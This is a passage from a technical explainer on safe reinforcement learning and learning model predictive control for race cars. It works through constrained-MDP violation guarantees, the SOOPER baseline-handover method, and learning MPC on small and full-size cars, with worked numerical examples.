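All of these bounds depend on the number of states, which is infinite for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) partly removes this limit by assuming that rewards, costs and next-state probabilities are linear functions of a known list of features, so data from one state also provide information about others. Its algorithm has zero violation in every episode, and the number of times it must run the safe policy grows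 only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

### Violations that cancel

Many other algorithms have guarantees about the sum of C(π) − d over all episodes. A policy whose expected cost is well below the threshold adds a negative term to this sum, which can cancel an earlier violation. The earlier learner, whose expected cost alternated between 40 and 10 with d = 25, adds +15 and then −15, so the sum returns to zero after every second episode. Yu, Lee and colleagues note that researchers have seen learners oscillate like this in practice.

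Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) object in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that avoiding a collision does not undo an earlier crash. A stricter measure adds up only the positive terms, which gives 7,500 for 1,000 episodes of the alternating learner. OptCMDP keeps this total to the order of √K. If the total were 100√K, it would be 10,000 after 10,000 laps and 100,000 after a million. The average excess per lap would fall from 1 to 0.1, but the total would keep growing, and much of it would come early, when it might wreck a real car.

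Zero violation per episode, which OptPess-LP guarantees, is stronger than either of these because it leaves nothing to cancel.

Within a lap, low costs at some steps can still offset high costs at others. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) rules this out by limiting the expected cost at each step. But the learner may exceed that limit while it explores, and the paper bounds only the total excess.

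### When no safe policy is known

A learner with no known safe policy cannot guarantee that its first lap meets the constraint. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, even in very simple problems with no states, a learner cannot both be safe in every episode and have its average regret shrink to zero without further information, such as a known safe policy. They consider it realistic to assume one is known because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint, which for a car could mean staying parked.

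Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs only the number c0, meaning that some policy has this cost but the learner does not know which one. It uses a multiplier, as in the earlier section on learned penalties, and aims for a tighter threshold than the real one:

new λ = max(0, λ + estimated cost + ε − d).

The safety allowance ε starts large and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the number of laps so far. It makes the multiplier rise faster. The early policies violate the constraint, but later ones stay far enough below d to offset those violations. The algorithm also needs less computation, because it can plan backwards from the end of the lap without solving a linear program.

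The regret grows at about the same rate as for OptPess-LP, and the total violation stays below a bound that does not depend on K. This total allows cancellation, so new violations can continue as long as safer laps offset them. Ignoring constant factors and logarithms, the bound for the coarse track is about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps off the track, equivalent to 3 × 10¹³ laps spent entirely in the gravel.

The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also adjusts the threshold. It plans with a threshold slightly above d, say 10.5, if the task allows small violations, and slightly below d, say 9.5, if it doesn't.

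Stradi and colleagues achieve constant total violation without cancellation. Their algorithm first spends a limited number of episodes looking for a strictly safe policy. One learner chooses policies to reduce violations, while another identifies the constraint that those policies violate most. The algorithm then uses the resulting policy as its baseline and, with high probability, commits no further violations. It also handles rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes, provided the costs keep the same distribution.

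Once it has a baseline, the method uses the kind of lottery described in the first section, with odds that depend on how bad the new policy could be. On the coarse track, the car could use a completely unknown policy for one lap in 19. The car can therefore start exploring immediately, whereas OptPess-LP first needs data from the baseline. As the car learns more about the new policy, it can use that policy more often.

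### Improving the baseline first

Stradi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's total violation grows more slowly than √K, its regret bound must depend on the margin. The margin in their result is the largest that any policy has, which may be much larger than the margin of the policy a team starts with.

A poor baseline can be improved. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) studies how to learn a baseline with a larger margin while keeping every episode feasible, and bounds the resulting regret. Suppose a car starts with a policy whose expected cost is 9 and finds a more careful one with an expected cost of 3. With d = 10, the margin rises from 1 to 7, so in a bound like the one for OptPess-LP, the part that grows with the number of episodes falls to a seventh. The careful policy may well be slower, but its larger margin lets the learner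 explore more.

### What can still happen on a single lap

All the zero-violation results concern a policy's expected cost, so a policy like Driver B's can serve as the safe baseline. If the policy spends one lap in 20 entirely off the coarse track and stays on the track in all other laps, c0 is 5, and OptPess-LP could run the policy for trillions of laps with zero violation.

The probability δ is the chance that the algorithm's error ranges fail at some point during training, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Setting δ to one in a million makes such a failure less likely but has no effect on how often a feasible policy has a bad lap. To limit bad laps, the designer has to change the constraint, for example by assigning a cost of 1 to any lap with more than 10 steps off the track and setting d to the acceptable share of such laps. The state then has to include the number of steps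 spent off the track so far. With 12 possible values for this count (0 to 10, and "more than 10"), the coarse track would have 1,200 states, and the growing part of the OptPess-LP bound would be about 42 times as large even if the margin stayed at 5. The margin would also have to shrink, because a lap's cost would now be at most 1.

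## A remote-controlled race car that learns from a cautious policy

The algorithms in the previous section could keep a car on its baseline for trillions of laps. Most of them also need a finite list of states, which a real car does not have. SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), which Wendl and colleagues at ETH Zurich published in January 2026, also starts from a safe baseline and aims to keep every episode within the threshold. It works with continuous positions and speeds, and the researchers used it to train a remote-controlled race car on real hardware.

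The car can switch policies within an episode. The learner drives as long as the baseline could still take over and finish within d. If the learner's next action would make that impossible, the baseline takes over.

### Making the cautious policy

A policy trained in a single simulator may exploit details that don't match the real car, such as slightly too much grip. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour, because a policy can do well on average across these versions and still fail on the real machine.

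SPiDR adds the uncertainty to the constraint by raising the cost of a step when the versions of the simulator predict different outcomes. Suppose ten simulated cars differ only in tyre grip. In a gentle turn at walking pace, all ten end up in nearly the same place, so the extra cost is close to zero. In a tight turn at speed, some slide and others do not, so the extra cost is large. A policy that keeps the raised total below d therefore tends to take corners slowly. In tests on two real robotic platforms, SPiDR stayed safe despite the gap between simulator and reality. Wendl and colleagues used it to train the baselines for their simulated transfer tasks.

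When the baseline came from recorded driving instead, the researchers trained a model on the records and then trained a policy inside that model. They lowered the policy's reward and raised its cost wherever the model was uncertain, which kept the policy close to situations in the records. A learned multiplier enforced the cost threshold.

### When the baseline takes over

After each real episode, SOOPER updates an ensemble, a set of neural networks that each predict what will follow from a given state and action. It uses the average of their predictions as its model of the car and the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty. The spread is usually small for manoeuvres the car has made many times and large for ones it has never made.

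SOOPER uses the ensemble to estimate future cost pessimistically. The estimate assumes that the car takes the learner's proposed action now and that the baseline drives from the next step on. It adds up, over all the remaining steps,

predicted cost + pessimism weight × disagreement between the networks.

Without discounting, the switching rule is:

- if cost so far + pessimistic future cost < d, the learner's action goes ahead;
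- otherwise the baseline takes over for the rest of the episode.

Take d = 25 and a car that has already spent 12. If the pessimistic estimate is 10, the total is 22 and the learner can act. If it is 14, the total is 26 and the baseline takes over. The same braking point could produce both results at different stages of training:

| Stage | Cost so far | Predicted future cost | Penalty for disagreement | Total | Who drives |
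|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12 | 7 | 7 | 26 | Baseline |
| Later | 12 | 7 | 3 | 22 | Learner |

The car and the corner are the same in both rows, but the later ensemble has more data about braking there, so its networks' predictions are closer together. The data doesn't have to include that exact braking point, because the networks can also learn about it from laps with slightly earlier braking.

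The rule rejects an action with a total of 26, but this total does not mean that the car is about to exceed the threshold. At the previous step, the rule had already checked that the baseline could take over from roughly the car's present position and finish below 25. SOOPER uses this check to handle the problem of a slow policy taking over from a fast car in the middle of a bend. The learner should never reach a speed from which the baseline cannot recover within the budget.

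The rule needs only a cost estimate, which a neural network can learn in advance, whereas filters built on predictive control compute a new escape route at each step. The rule also counts the cost the car has already incurred, so the learner has more freedom after a clean start to the lap.

### Imagined laps that end at the handover

The learner gets most of its practice in episodes that the ensemble generates, where it can try dangerous manoeuvres because no real car moves. A generated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the baseline. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would collect from that point.

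The slow driver from the first section covers 1,000 metres in 1,000 steps. Suppose the learner covers 600 metres in the first 400 steps of an imagined lap, then brakes so late that the rule hands control to the slow driver. The slow driver would cover another 600 metres in the remaining 600 steps, so the lap scores 1,200. On another imagined lap, the learner brakes a little earlier, covers 590 metres in the first 400 steps and avoids the handover. It then covers 840 metres in the remaining 600 steps and scores 1,430. Training therefore favours the earlier braking point, and the slow driver takes over less often.

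If the handover reward were zero, the lap with the handover would score only 600, less than a cautious 700-metre lap without one, even though the real car would cover 1,200 metres with the baseline's help. If the reward were 1,000, the same lap would score 1,600, and training would encourage the learner to trigger the handover on purpose. Wendl and colleagues note that earlier methods left the designer to choose this reward.

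Ending episodes this way turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, which standard learning algorithms can solve without a multiplier that could overshoot or oscillate. To test the idea, the researchers removed the endings in two tasks, swinging up a pendulum on a cart and driving a simulated race car. Costs stayed high because the learner received no signal when its actions would have triggered a handover to the baseline. With the endings in place, costs fell and handovers became less frequent.

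The learner also receives a bonus in its imagined episodes for visiting states and actions on which the networks' predictions differ. Part of this bonus encourages it to look for better driving among the policies the rule already allows, and the rest encourages it to enlarge that set. The best racing line may fail the check at first because the ensemble has too little data on it, and collecting the data that would show the line is safe may require driving a stretch of track that offers no extra reward. A learner that followed reward alone might never collect those data.

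*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) had already combined optimism about unknown dynamics with pessimism about the constraint. Under regularity assumptions, it provably stays safe while it learns and reaches a near-optimal policy in finite time. However, it first explores without regard to reward, so the car may drive very badly during that phase. SOOPER puts the reward and both kinds of exploration into one objective, and its theory covers the reward lost in every episode as well as the quality of the final policy.

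The size of the bonus still needs tuning. On the pendulum task, a small bonus left the safe set too small and a large one wasted episodes on exploration, although the size mattered less as training went on.

### The two theorems

The first theorem of Wendl and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the combination of learner and baseline has an expected discounted cost of at most d in every episode. The second limits the regret over N episodes to the order of

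Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ is the most that the data from those episodes could reveal about how the car moves. For the average regret per episode to shrink to zero, Γ has to grow more slowly than the seventh root of N. That is true of very smooth dynamics, for which Γ grows like a power of log N, but the bound may say nothing useful about rougher ones.

Both theorems depend on these assumptions:

- The next state is a fixed function of the present state and action plus Gaussian noise, which has the same spread at every step and is independent from one step to the next.
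- The dynamics, reward, cost and uncertainty change gradually, with known limits on how fast.
- The dynamics belong to a known family of smooth functions, with a known limit on their complexity.
- The model is calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true next state lies within the model's error range for every state and action at once.
- The baseline meets the constraint under every version of the dynamics that is plausible at the start. From every state, its expected future cost is also no higher than that of the optimal policy.

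The last part of the baseline assumption is hard to satisfy. A cautious policy that has only driven slowly may handle a slide worse than the best racing policy, and would then have a higher expected cost from that state. Wendl and colleagues remark that in this case SOOPER converges to the best policy among those from which the baseline can always safely take over. On a track, a poor baseline could therefore limit the car's final speed as well as its speed during learning.

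The proof divides each episode's regret into the part caused by planning with an imperfect model and the part caused by handovers that a driver with full knowledge would not have needed. Both parts shrink as the model becomes less uncertain.

### Good luck, bad luck and the average

The proof of the safety theorem appears to have a gap. The theorem limits the average cost over all possible laps, but the rule checks the cost of the lap in progress, and the two can differ when the car's movements are random.

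Suppose d is 25 and the car has spent nothing. The learner proposes an action after which, depending on a gust of wind, the baseline's remaining cost will be either 0 or 40 with equal probability. The average is 20, so the action passes. If the wind is bad, the baseline takes over and the lap costs 40. If the wind is good, the rule sees a car with nothing spent and nothing predicted, and allows the same gamble again. The expected cost of the episode is then

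½ × 40 + ½ × 20 = 30,

which is above the threshold, although the model was exact and every action passed the check. The proof bounds the cost after a handover by an average over good and bad luck at the previous step, but handovers tend to follow bad luck.

The excess is at most the amount by which one step of bad luck can push the baseline's expected total above d. At 60 decisions a second, that amount is probably small unless a single step can turn a safe car into a crashed one. A different rule would remove the problem. It would add up the increases in expected cost caused by each of the learner's actions, and stop the learner before the sum exceeds the baseline's margin. In the example, the baseline alone has an expected cost of zero, so the margin is 25. The first gamble uses 20 of it, and the remaining 5 is too little for a second.

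The regret theorem has a related difficulty. Its proof requires the optimal policy to stay below the threshold by some fixed amount on every possible lap, but bases this on the policy's average cost. A driver whose laps cost 0 or 49 with equal probability averages 24.5 and is feasible, but the rule would interrupt the high-cost laps even with a perfect model. If the baseline is slower, each interruption loses reward, and the regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Neither difficulty arises if the car always starts from the same place and the same actions always have the same result.

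### Five simulated transfers

For each of five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained a baseline under one set of physical conditions and continued learning under another.

| Task | Source of cost | What differs from the training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2: a robot moves to a series of goals | Hazard zones; hitting movable vases | Strength of the motors |
| RaceCar: a car drives to a goal | Hitting obstacles; leaving the arena | Tyre forces, missing in training |
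| CartpoleSwingup: a cart swings up a pendulum | Cart too far from the centre | Pole length and motor strength |
| HumanoidWalk | Joint positions outside their limits | Friction and motor strength |
| WalkerWalk: a two-legged robot | Joint speeds above their limits | Torso length and motor strength |

They compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same baseline. Primal-Dual uses a learned multiplier. CRPO raises reward when the cost is acceptable and lowers cost when it is not. Neither of these two methods guarantees safety during learning.

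The third method, SAILR, comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) and is the most similar to SOOPER. It also hands over to a backup policy and trains the learner on a modified problem with no explicit constraint. Its rule for handing over uses the "advantage" of an action, the difference in expected cost between taking that action and letting the backup policy act. The safety guarantee covers training and later use if the rule belongs to a suitable class and the learning algorithm nearly solves the modified problem. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's performance guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, without formal conditions to ensure that they do.

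The researchers recorded the highest cost each method reached during training. This measure is close to the strict standard from the first section, which requires every policy used during learning to be feasible. They estimated costs from batches of 128 episodes and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. SOOPER met the constraint in all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that met the constraint on the same task.

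SOOPER also stayed within the constraint on a version of the pendulum task where its only input was small greyscale images, and on a simpler goal-reaching task with a baseline trained on two million recorded transitions. Each transition consists of a state, the action taken and the next state.

Several experiments each changed one part of the method. A version that kept the switching rule but trained the learner with CRPO was safe, but it learned more slowly and ended with less reward. The rule therefore seems to account for much of the safety, while the imagined episodes that end at the handover improve learning. On PointGoal2, three baselines with different degrees of caution all led to good final policies without violations.

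Another experiment tested whether the baseline needs to perform the task well. A robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its baseline had trained on. One version of the method fell back on that baseline, and another on a hand-written policy that only braked. Both learners began as copies of the trained baseline. The braking fallback satisfied the constraint, but its learner improved more slowly. Two other versions, whose learners started from scratch, failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, even though one of them could fall back on the trained baseline. A cautious policy is useful as a starting point for learning as well as for emergencies. Hard braking might also be unsafe for a car already in a fast bend.

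### The real car

The remote-controlled car makes 60 decisions a second and has to avoid three tyres to reach a goal behind them. Cameras track its position, and both the tracking and the controls have delays. Wendl and colleagues trained the baseline in a simulator built from physical equations, then let SOOPER continue learning on the real car.

The cost at each step is

(kinetic energy of the car, for each obstacle it is touching) + (1 if it is outside the arena).

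A step counts as contact with an obstacle when the car's position is within a set radius of the obstacle's centre. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so contact at 3 metres per second has nine times the cost per step of contact at 1 metre per second. For a car weighing 2 kilograms, the energy in joules equals the square of the speed in metres per second. With a threshold of 25, such a car would reach the threshold after touching a tyre for 25 steps, or about 0.4 seconds, at 1 metre per second, or for one step at 5 metres per second. Spending 25 steps outside the arena would also reach it.

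This cost reflects physical harm more closely than a count of skids or brake uses, but adding the two terms still requires someone to decide how many joules are as bad as a step outside the arena. The appendix that defines the cost does not give the car's threshold, so readers cannot convert the published result into a number or severity of collisions.

Over five seeds, SOOPER's reward rose to about twice the baseline's, while its mean cost stayed within the constraint throughout learning. Wendl and colleagues also ran CRPO on the same car for comparison, and they describe that run as unsafe on their project page.

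The car can double its reward without driving twice as fast. The reward at each step is the distance gained towards the goal, plus 1 if the car is within 0.3 of the goal, minus small penalties for large or abrupt control inputs. The distance gained cannot add up to more than the car's starting distance from the goal, so if episodes continue after the car arrives, most of the reward can come from the steps it spends at the goal. In a 200-step episode, a car that arrived after 100 steps instead of 150 would double that part of its reward.

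As with Driver B's rare bad laps, a mean cost within the constraint could also hide an occasional serious crash.

In a second experiment on the same car, the researchers trained a new cautious policy on recorded data and used it as the baseline. They collected the data by having the simulator-trained policy drive the real car for 25,000 transitions, or about ten minutes. SOOPER again improved on its baseline and met the constraint throughout, with five seeds. Training on the recorded data required no simulator, but the policy that collected it had been trained in one. A team without a simulator would need a human driver or a hand-tuned controller to collect the data.

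### Where the car departs from the theory

The theory gives a formula for the pessimism weight. Leaving out two factors that depend on the size of the cost and the model's error range, it is

γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √number of state variables) / noise.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a state with six variables, a noise level of one centimetre per step, and a value of 1 for each omitted factor, the weight is about 34,000 per metre. If the networks disagreed by a single millimetre at one step, the penalty would be 34. That exceeds a threshold of 25, so the baseline would almost always drive instead of the learner.

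In practice, researchers can tune the weight. On the pendulum task, a larger weight made the constraint hold more reliably, and a smaller one gave more reward. Tuning makes the method usable, but the safety theorem no longer applies. Tuning is also difficult on a new car, because the only direct way to find out that the weight is too small is to see the car exceed its threshold.

Calibration is equally hard to verify. The theorem requires error ranges that contain the true value for every state and action, but the experiments estimate error from the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. Networks trained on the same laps can agree on a wrong prediction. If all the laps were slow, every network might predict that grip keeps rising with steering angle, and the networks would disagree little at a speed where the real tyres lose grip. Wendl and colleagues report that the ensemble's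 estimates were reliable in their experiments.

The car's cost function also violates the theory's requirement that cost change gradually. It jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the arena, and jumps again when a moving car crosses an obstacle's radius. A designer could replace each jump with a steep slope, but the bound loosens as the slope gets steeper.

Delays cause a different problem because they make the next state depend on past commands as well as the present one. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the car would still be carrying out the command from three steps earlier, and at 3 metres per second it would travel 15 centimetres before a new command had any effect. The model therefore has to include those past commands in the state or treat their effect as noise, which would not be independent from one step to the next.

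The researchers did test one departure from Gaussian noise by adding random errors to the actions in all five simulated tasks. The errors were as large as an eighth of the full control range in either direction. The baselines had trained without these errors, yet SOOPER stayed within the constraint and lost little performance. This is good evidence that SOOPER is robust to noisy controls, but the test does not cover a steady error such as a delay.

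The simulated race car experiment tests a different kind of systematic error. Its baseline was trained on a model that leaves out the forces between tyre and ground, so the training car could not slide as the test car could. SPiDR's built-in caution made up for the difference in these tests.

Both the simulated and the real car had to reach a goal in a rectangular arena. The part of the cost for leaving the arena resembles a track limit, but a car heading for the goal can usually keep well away from the edge. On a circuit, the fastest line runs close to the edge for much of the lap, and the car enters most bends at a speed the cautious policy would never choose. Handovers would therefore often happen in a bend, where it is hardest to meet the assumption that the baseline is at least as safe as the best policy.

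## Slow first laps as the starting point for learning predictive control

SOOPER keeps a baseline policy ready to take over at any moment, whereas the method in *Learning How to Autonomously Race a Car* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) needs only a recording of two slow laps by a one-tenth-scale car. The controller then drives a faster lap in which every short plan ends at a position and speed near those in the recording. It adds the new lap to the recording and repeats the process.

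### Planning about a second ahead

The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which some safety filters also use to check another controller's commands. A model predicts the car's position and speed at each of the next N steps for any sequence of steering and acceleration commands. The controller searches for the best sequence, sends the car only the first command, measures where the car went, and plans again. Rosolia and Borrelli's controller plans 12 steps ahead, ten times a second, so each plan covers 1.2 seconds.

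The model describes the car's position by its distance along the centre line and its lateral distance e from that line. Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli (2016), in *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control*, tested an earlier version of the method in a simulator with this track limit:

−1.6 m ≤ e ≤ 1.6 m at every planned step.

The 1.6-metre limit already accounts for the car's width. It is a hard constraint, not a total allowed over the lap such as d = 25, so the controller rejects any plan that reaches 1.61 metres at even one step, however much time the plan would save.

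The bound comes from the dimensions of the track and the chosen definition of leaving it, not from another agent's behaviour.

A plan can also obey the limit and still leave the car unable to obey it just after the plan ends. Suppose each plan covers one second and the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, so a hairpin enters the plan only when it is 30 metres away. If the car has to slow to 10 metres per second and can brake at most at 10 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres. No plan can now keep the car on the track, even though every earlier plan did. Longer plans would help, but they take longer to compute.

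### Ending each plan at a stored state

Learning MPC solves this problem by restricting where a plan can end. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, set out the basic method, which works like this on a track:

1. Drive a slow lap within the limits and store the car's state and command at every step. The state includes position, heading, speed and yaw rate.
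2. Label each stored state with the number of steps the car took to reach the finish from there.
3. On the next lap, consider only plans that obey the limits and end at a stored state. Choose the one for which the number of steps in the plan plus the label of its final state is smallest.
4. Carry out the first command and plan again.
5. When the lap is complete, add it to the store and go back to step 2.

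Suppose the slow lap takes 150 steps of 0.1 seconds at a constant 1.2 metres per second, so the car moves 0.12 metres per step. On a straight, it can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared. A 12-step plan has to end at a state the slow car visited, so the car must be back at 1.2 metres per second by then. It can accelerate for six steps to 2.4 metres per second, then brake for six. It covers 2.16 metres in those 12 steps, which took the slow car 18 steps. The stored state at that point is 132 steps from the finish, so the predicted lap time is 12 + 132 = 144 steps.

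The car carries out only the first command of each plan, and the next plan again has 12 steps in which to slow down. The car can therefore keep accelerating as long as it could still brake to 1.2 metres per second within 12 steps, which limits it to 3.6 metres per second. Once it has stored a lap that reaches this speed on the straight, later plans can end at 3.6 metres per second, which raises the limit on a long straight to 6. The stored states before a bend are slower, so the car must always be able to slow to a speed at which it has already taken the bend.

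### Why the constraint stays satisfiable

Rosolia and Borrelli's 2016 paper proves two results for an exact model with no disturbances. The first is that the controller always has an allowed plan. At the start of the lap, the first 12 steps of an earlier lap provide one. After the car carries out the first command of any allowed plan, it is exactly where the plan predicted, and the other 11 steps still lead to a stored state. Adding the command that the car used in that state on the earlier lap gives a new 12-step plan that stays on the track and ends at the next stored state. The controller therefore has an allowed plan at every step.

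The second result is that lap times never get worse. At the start, copying the slow lap gives a predicted time of 150 steps, so the best plan's predicted time is at most 150. In the example, it is 144. After one step, the old plan with its extra command has a predicted 143 steps left, and the controller replaces it only with a plan that is at least as fast. The predicted remaining time falls by at least one at every step, so the whole lap takes at most 144 steps.

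Rosolia and Borrelli also simulated a case that met these conditions, in which a simplified car had to go round an obstacle and stop at a target. The first run took 39 steps, and later runs took 21, 18, 17 and 16, after which the time stopped improving. A separate solver, started from the final path, arrived at the same path, so the path was locally optimal. This means that no small change would improve it, although a very different route might be faster.

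The proof requires less of the baseline than the theories behind OptPess-LP and SOOPER do. The baseline has to complete one run within the limits, which a race car can do by following a path at very low speed. The team does not have to know the baseline's expected cost, and the baseline does not have to recover from states it never visited.

### Approximations for a real car

Searching through separate stored states is slow, so the version for the one-tenth-scale car lets the plan end at any weighted average of 40 stored states. These are the 20 states closest to the planned endpoint, measured along the track, from each of the last two laps. The time to the finish is averaged in the same way. The controller has to choose a command every 100 milliseconds, and it could solve this problem in less than 10 milliseconds on average, compared with 90 for an earlier version.

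Averaging is safe for a linear system because if one command takes a first state to its successor and another takes a second state to its successor, the average command takes the average state to the average successor. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017) uses this property to keep both guarantees for linear systems.

A car's dynamics are not linear, so averaging stored states introduces an error. The sideways force needed in a bend grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 1 unit at 1 metre per second needs 9 units at 3 metres per second. The average of these two forces is 5 units, but a car at the average speed of 2 metres per second needs only 4, so 5 would make it turn too tightly. The error is small when the stored states are similar.

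The controller also has to learn how the car responds to commands. The equations that turn speed and heading into a new position are pure geometry, so they need no learning. For forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate, the controller fits a formula to the 80 stored points most similar to the car's predicted state. For yaw rate, the formula is

next yaw rate = a × forward speed + b × sideways speed + c × yaw rate + d′ × steering angle + constant.

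Points closer to the predicted state have more weight in the fit. The controller fits new coefficients for each step of the plan, so the model can differ between a straight and a bend.

The store holds only the last two laps, so the slow laps drop out early in training. From then on, the car relies on its own recent laps for safe endpoints.

### Twenty-nine laps on the small car

Rosolia and Borrelli tested the method on the Berkeley Autonomous Race Car (BARC), using an oval track and an L-shaped one. The car began with two laps at a constant 1.2 metres per second. Its lap time then fell, settling after 29 laps. By then, the car was cutting the corners, braking just before each bend and accelerating out of it.

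The paper plots the lap times but does not list them, though sideways acceleration gives some idea of the improvement. It peaked at close to 1g, about the limit for tyres with a friction coefficient of 1. In a bend with a one-metre radius, the initial speed produces about 0.15g, and reaching 1g takes about 3.1 metres per second, 2.6 times the initial speed.

The paper mentions neither contact with the edge of the track nor softening the constraint, a common MPC technique that lets a plan cross the boundary at a high penalty when no other plan exists. Softening would bring back the fixed weights used in Sophy's reward, but only as a last resort.

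### Where the guarantee stops

UC Berkeley says on its *Indy Autonomous Challenge* page that the method guarantees safety and improved performance on a race track. The theorems support this only for a car that matches its model exactly, and Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli acknowledge that racing does not meet this condition. They tested the method in simulation on a single corner, starting from a slow run, and the learned path reached the 1.6-metre limit. On the 45th run, the largest error in predicting sideways speed one step ahead was 0.05 metres per second. An error of that size lasting one second would move the car five centimetres, enough to put a car already at the limit outside it.

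Once the car is outside the boundary, the strict version of the controller has no allowed plan, because every plan starts at the car's current position. A designer could set the planning limit at 1.5 metres to leave room for error, but the car would lose a little time, and the designer would have to choose the size of the margin.

Averaging stored states invalidates the proof even if the model is exact. The proof also assumes that every lap begins in the same state, but a real car crosses the line faster on each new lap. Rosolia and Borrelli handle this by storing laps in consecutive pairs, so that plans near the finish can end at states beyond the line.

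*Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) accounts for uncertainty when building the safe set for linear systems. The method starts from a safe but inefficient policy and enlarges the set of states from which it can complete the task. This is closer to what a race car needs, but it doesn't cover a car whose tyres respond nonlinearly.

### Learning only the model's mistakes

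A car needs data from fast driving before it can drive fast safely, but it has to drive fast to collect them. Xue, Zhu and Borrelli (2023), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing*, try to make the early, slower laps more useful. They start with a physical model of the car and learn only the difference between its predictions and what happened:

next state = physical model's prediction + learned correction.

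If there is too little data for a good correction, the controller still has the physical model. The 2019 method learns the whole response of speed and yaw rate from data, so its early models can be badly wrong. In simulation, its model eventually became as accurate as the new method's, but only after several laps with much larger errors.

Xue and colleagues compared the methods on BARC cars whose tyres had a measured friction coefficient of 0.9. They ran each version ten times for up to 20 laps. A run failed if the car lost control or crossed the track boundary.

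| Model used by the controller | Average time on lap 20 (s) | Average laps before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model with friction of 0.7, no learning | 6.29 | No failures in 20 laps |
| Physical model with friction of 1.2, no learning | 5.42 | 18.9 |
| Whole response learned, as in the 2019 method | None reached lap 20 | 4.2 |
| Physical model with learned correction | 5.51 | No failures in 20 laps |

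The highest speed in a bend grows with the square root of friction, so a model with friction of 0.7 underestimates it by about 12 per cent, which is roughly consistent with the first car's slower laps. A model with friction of 1.2 overestimates the speed by about 15 per cent. The car using that model was slightly faster than the one with the learned correction, but it crossed the boundary after 17 to 19 laps in several runs, so a team that looked only at lap times would have picked the wrong controller.

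Whether the 2019 method failed also depended on tuning. The planner penalizes abrupt changes in steering and acceleration, and a lower penalty lets the car change its driving more quickly from lap to lap. In simulation, the 2019 method completed 20 laps at the two highest penalties and was faster than the new method at both. At the three lower penalties, it failed after four to nine laps, while the new method completed all 20 and reached its best lap times. The real cars ran with one of those lower penalties.

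Ten runs without a failure are encouraging but, as with the drone flights, too few to establish a low failure rate.

Xue and colleagues also tried the method on a full-size, 800-kilogram Indy Lights car at Putnam Park Road Course in Indiana. An ordinary MPC first drove three laps along the centre line at 10 metres per second. The learning controller then gradually took the corners faster and moved closer to the track boundary. Slow laps can therefore start the learning process on a full-size car, but Xue and colleagues did not compare the learning controller with another controller in this test.

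Several papers from 2026 also correct a physical model with data. *Track-centric Iterative Learning for Global Trajectory Optimization in Autonomous Racing* (2026) learns the model's errors in speed and yaw rate with a Gaussian process, a regression method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It then uses the corrected model to search for a better trajectory for the whole lap. *SPLIT* (2026) updates a similar correction as new data arrive, because tyre forces change with temperature, pressure and the road surface, and a correction learned on cold tyres may be wrong a few laps later.

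Running a Gaussian process inside MPC takes a lot of computation. *MAP2* (2026) instead applies the correction to a table that gives the steering angle for a desired sideways acceleration and speed. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) uses a learned correction based on the car's recent states and commands, so it can capture delayed effects such as tyre or actuator response.

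*SIT-LMPC*, a variant of learning MPC, still starts from an initial trajectory and builds up a safe set, but it solves many planning problems at once with different penalties for breaking the constraints. It then searches for the best solution that satisfies the constraints, so the designer does not have to find one penalty that works everywhere. Zhao, Schlueter and colleagues (2025) applied learning MPC to drones flying through gates, and the lap time fell over three iterations.

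### Control in full-size racing

The main full-size driverless racing series include the Indy Autonomous Challenge and the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL). Papers from teams in both describe model predictive control (MPC) as a central part of their systems in 2025 and 2026.

*Benchmarking Empirical and Learning-Based Approaches for Feedforward Steering Control in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes the three-layer system that the Technical University of Munich's A2RL car used in 2025. A planner chose a path and speed, an MPC calculated the accelerations needed to follow them, and lower-level controllers turned the accelerations into commands for the car. The paper compares two conventional and two learned ways to predict the steering angle for a desired acceleration. The planner still chooses the path when the steering prediction is learned.

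*Driving Context-guided Model Predictive Planning and Control for Autonomous Car Racing* (2026) reports a lap of 58.76 seconds by an autonomous system that used predictive models for both planning and control. The system set this time on the north configuration of the Yas Marina Circuit during A2RL's second season. A former Formula 1 driver took 57.57 seconds in the same car with the same setup, so the autonomous system was about 2 per cent slower.

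The team deliberately overestimated the engine's power in the planner's model, so the planned speed on the straights was higher than the car could reach, which kept the car at full throttle. The error is fairly harmless because the car reaches the next bend more slowly than planned. Overestimating grip would be much more dangerous, as the small cars with a friction setting of 1.2 showed.

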